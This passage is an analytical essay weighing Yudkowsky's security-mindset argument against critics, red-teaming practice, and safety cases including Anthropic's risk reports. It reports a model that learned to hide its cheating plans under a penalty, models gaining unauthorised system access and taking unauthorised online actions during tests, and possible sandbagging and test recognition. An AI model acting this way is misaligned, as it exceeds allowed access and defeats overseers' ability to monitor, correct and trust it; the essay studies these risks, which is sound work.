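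Some current training is close to the design that Christiano thought nobody would choose. Baker and colleagues trained a model to score well on its tasks and penalized it for writing down plans to cheat. The model learned to cheat without writing down its plans, which was the closest substitute the penalty allowed. This is only one experiment, but it is a real case of what Yudkowsky described.

### Security by removing assumptions

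Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017), a fictional conversation between a security professional and a philanthropist, distinguishes two skills rather than recommending better patches. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block each one, while those with the full security mindset also look for the assumptions that a system's security depends on and try to get rid of them.

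His example is a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file, then encrypts it and hides the key, and might then hide seven keys in seven places. In every version the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Someone who has found a way to read the disk can probably read all seven keys, so they aren't separate obstacles.

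A better design stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still has nothing that the computer will accept as a password.

The dialogue recommends letting an AI use only the methods its operators have approved, rather than any method they have not banned. It also says that an AI should never run a search that would hurt people if it found something. By this standard, the programmers in the heroin story should have built an AI that does not search for harmful plans, instead of repeatedly trying to make the search come up empty. According to the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, such thinking is especially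 important for very new kinds of system, whose builders have no established practice to copy.

Nobody has found the equivalent of a hash for a language model's aims. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to get beyond "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" (AGI is AI with general abilities like a person's) to factual statements about which sets of weights training can reach. He sketched such a statement but admitted that it wasn't good enough. A list of approved methods is more practical and would limit the harm from unforeseen plans, but it would also rule out unforeseen good plans, which are a large part of what people want from advanced AI.

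### Pope's reply

In 2023 the alignment researcher Quintin Pope responded to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He rejects the comparison with computer security, mainly because training has no adversary. Attackers adapt to security measures, so one that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. But if a training method produces an AI with decent values 99% of the time, it will presumably keep doing so, because the training process doesn't search for ways to defeat it.

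People attack finished models with jailbreaks, but Pope points out that the model isn't trying to jailbreak itself. Almost anyone might act badly under torture, but we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. He thinks it matters more whether an AI steers towards or away from situations in which its values would fail.

Pope also argues that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from another field to apply. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a model without doing much damage. They can also record how training on each of two tasks changed a model's weights, add both sets of changes to the original weights, and get a model that is good at both tasks. An encryption system could not be expected to work after changes like these.

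This second argument is weaker, because the examples involve changes that nobody chose for their bad effects. Image classifiers also tolerate a lot of random noise, but an attacker can fool them with a much smaller, carefully chosen change.

The point about adversaries is better, though Yudkowsky's dialogue had partly anticipated it. The security professional in the dialogue says that the real difficulty is optimisation, a systematic search for particular outcomes, whether or not an enemy is doing the searching. Training is a search for weights that score well, so if the scoring rewards some kind of cheating, training may well find it even with no adversary involved. A critic made much the same point in the comments on Pope's post. Pope and the critic agreed that the training process isn't trying to trick anyone, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. They disagreed about how readily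 training produces such an AI, and settling that requires experiments rather than analogies.

Even a steady 99% success rate might not be good enough. If each of 20 successive models had an independent 1% chance of bad values, there would be an 18% chance that at least one had them. We could accept this risk if people would catch the bad model early, but not if it could do irreparable harm first.

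Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. A commenter suggested that he look into childproofing. Both are right, since parents put locks on cupboards without treating the child as an enemy or expecting the locks to teach good values. In a brief reply, Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long", asked for its strongest point, and objected that Pope had responded to an unrehearsed podcast when Yudkowsky had stated his views more carefully elsewhere.

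### A good record so far

More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to the kind of evidence Yudkowsky uses. They say his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies. They are not neutral, since they are responding to claims that their own work will destroy the world.

The complaint has some force against the heroin story, because the AI in it takes out the garbage right up to the disaster, so a model that behaves well today is no evidence against the story. But the argument also predicts that misbehaviour will keep returning in slightly different forms as models improve, and people could check that now. A developer could list the misbehaviours it has corrected and look for a close variant of each in the next model. If these variants became rarer from one model to the next, Yudkowsky's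 argument would look much weaker.

In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic gives experience with earlier models as its first reason for thinking that its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. That experience is evidence, but there isn't much of it. After 20 models without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any given model causes one is still about 14%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The calculation also assumes that the next model resembles the previous 20, and Yudkowsky argues that a more capable model will have options the others lacked.

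*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Such fears aren't measurements, but employees may have seen models that outsiders haven't.

### Raising the cost of failure

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft take a third position, that the work will never end but is still worth doing. They call it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee that AI is safe, and cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing some output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Training can make that prompt harder to find.

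They therefore aim, as Schechter did, to make an attack cost the attacker more than it would gain them. Break-fix cycles, like the ones Microsoft used on Phi-3, are one way to do this. Because repairs may bring new risks, the team suggests continuing attack and defence together. Laws can raise the cost further by punishing attackers and requiring companies to take security seriously.

Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will follow the same course as buffer overflows, which still occur but cause much less trouble than they did in the early 2000s. The example partly supports the critics of patching, because much of that improvement came from safer programming languages and protections built into compilers and operating systems, and patching individual overflows could not have achieved it. Bullwinkel and colleagues themselves credit layers of defence and secure design.

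Their practical advice also goes beyond patching. Developers should assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has been given. In one operation, the red team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made video file to reach internal systems. The service's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which would also limit the harm from any later flaw in it.

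Making an attack expensive makes sense when the attacker is a person with a budget, but it helps less when the danger comes from the model's own aims. In that case, repeated correction can keep the danger under control only if somebody notices each failure, the failure does limited harm, and the developers can still correct the model afterwards.

All of this holds in Yudkowsky's story until near the end. The programmers see each plan before the AI acts on it, and the AI lets them change its goals. He concedes that the story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

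Incidents in 2026 show how these conditions can hold in practice, and how narrowly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, in which the model was meant to have internet access.

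People noticed these failures, the company survived them, and within a month it had announced changes to its security and training. But people could respond only after the models had acted. Anthropic also blames two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both in documents about earlier models. The persistence of these faults differs from the substitution that Yudkowsky predicts, but it shows that noticing a fault is not enough to correct it.

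### The parts of a safety case

A company can go beyond promising to keep fixing flaws by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a specified use and setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have since adopted them.

A safety case has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. The clinic's main claim might be that patients cannot read each other's letters. The argument would be that every request passes through one routine, which compares the name on the letter with the name on the account. The evidence would include a record showing that no other code has the database password, and a reviewer's report on the routine. If the clinic instead stated the main claim and attached a list of failed attacks, it would have left out the argument.

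*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds this omission in work on AI. One published framework uses only evidence to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. More generally, the paper complains that such cases present a model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release. It argues that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Schell made nearly the same complaint about computers in 1979.

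Their own example begins with the claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. They divide this into claims about particular dangers, such as a model that deceives its developers or helps someone make a weapon. For each danger, they examine what the developers did during training, at release and afterwards. People should keep a safety case for as long as the system lasts and revise it when something changes. Otherwise it becomes "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made.

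It is less clear that their version would escape the problem. For weapons knowledge, they suggest training a model on people's preferences and then, because this is imperfect, training it to reason about written rules. They cite OpenAI and Apollo's work on covert action as an example of reducing risk this way, but part of that improvement may have come from the model recognising tests. They also expect formal proof to be difficult for large neural networks. A case built on their plan would record the developers' decisions much better, but the evidence that those decisions worked would still come largely from tests.

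*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that safety cases transfer badly to AI because they traditionally rely on a stable design with clear boundaries and known ways of failing. A language model's abilities emerge unpredictably from training, and its risks change when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. A safety case for one version may not hold for the next.

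### What Anthropic's case claims

In 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on whether its models might sabotage its work or otherwise act harmfully on their own. It concluded that the risk that they would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* called this the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model. The August 2026 report is more ambitious. It runs to 186 pages and covers an unreleased model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

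*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how the report's eight main claims about misalignment fit together. The total risk is a sum over several kinds of misalignment, and the risk from each kind is a product of probabilities, so one very low probability can keep the product small. For misalignment it has already seen, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. For severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour almost everywhere, it calls the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work. Anthropic's argument there depends mainly on the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

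Anthropic gives four reasons for that claim: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an account of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. By a rough judgement, three of these reasons would still stand if nobody had attacked the system, so the claim rests on more than test results.

However, the report rates the four reasons as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. How much the combination adds depends on whether the reasons could all fail together. If each had an independent one in four chance of being misleading, all four would mislead only once in 256 times. But Anthropic judged its earlier models partly by tests too. If models have learned to recognise tests, both the old and new results may look too good, and the four reasons become more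 likely to fail together, like the seven keys on one disk. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* treats another claim as the most important, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which means roughly the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. A model without this skill would be fairly safe even if it had bad aims. This may well be the best part of the case for present models, because developers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its aims. But a model that deliberately underperformed on these measurements would seem safer than it was, and the claim will get harder to defend as models improve.

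Writing the argument down at least lets outsiders find fault with it, whereas a table of clean test results would give them much less to dispute. METR (2026), a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the previous report, published in February, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR replied, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

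The value of such a review depends on its terms, as it did when computer vendors chose and paid their own evaluators. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August case for METR. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. They expect different terms for future reviews.
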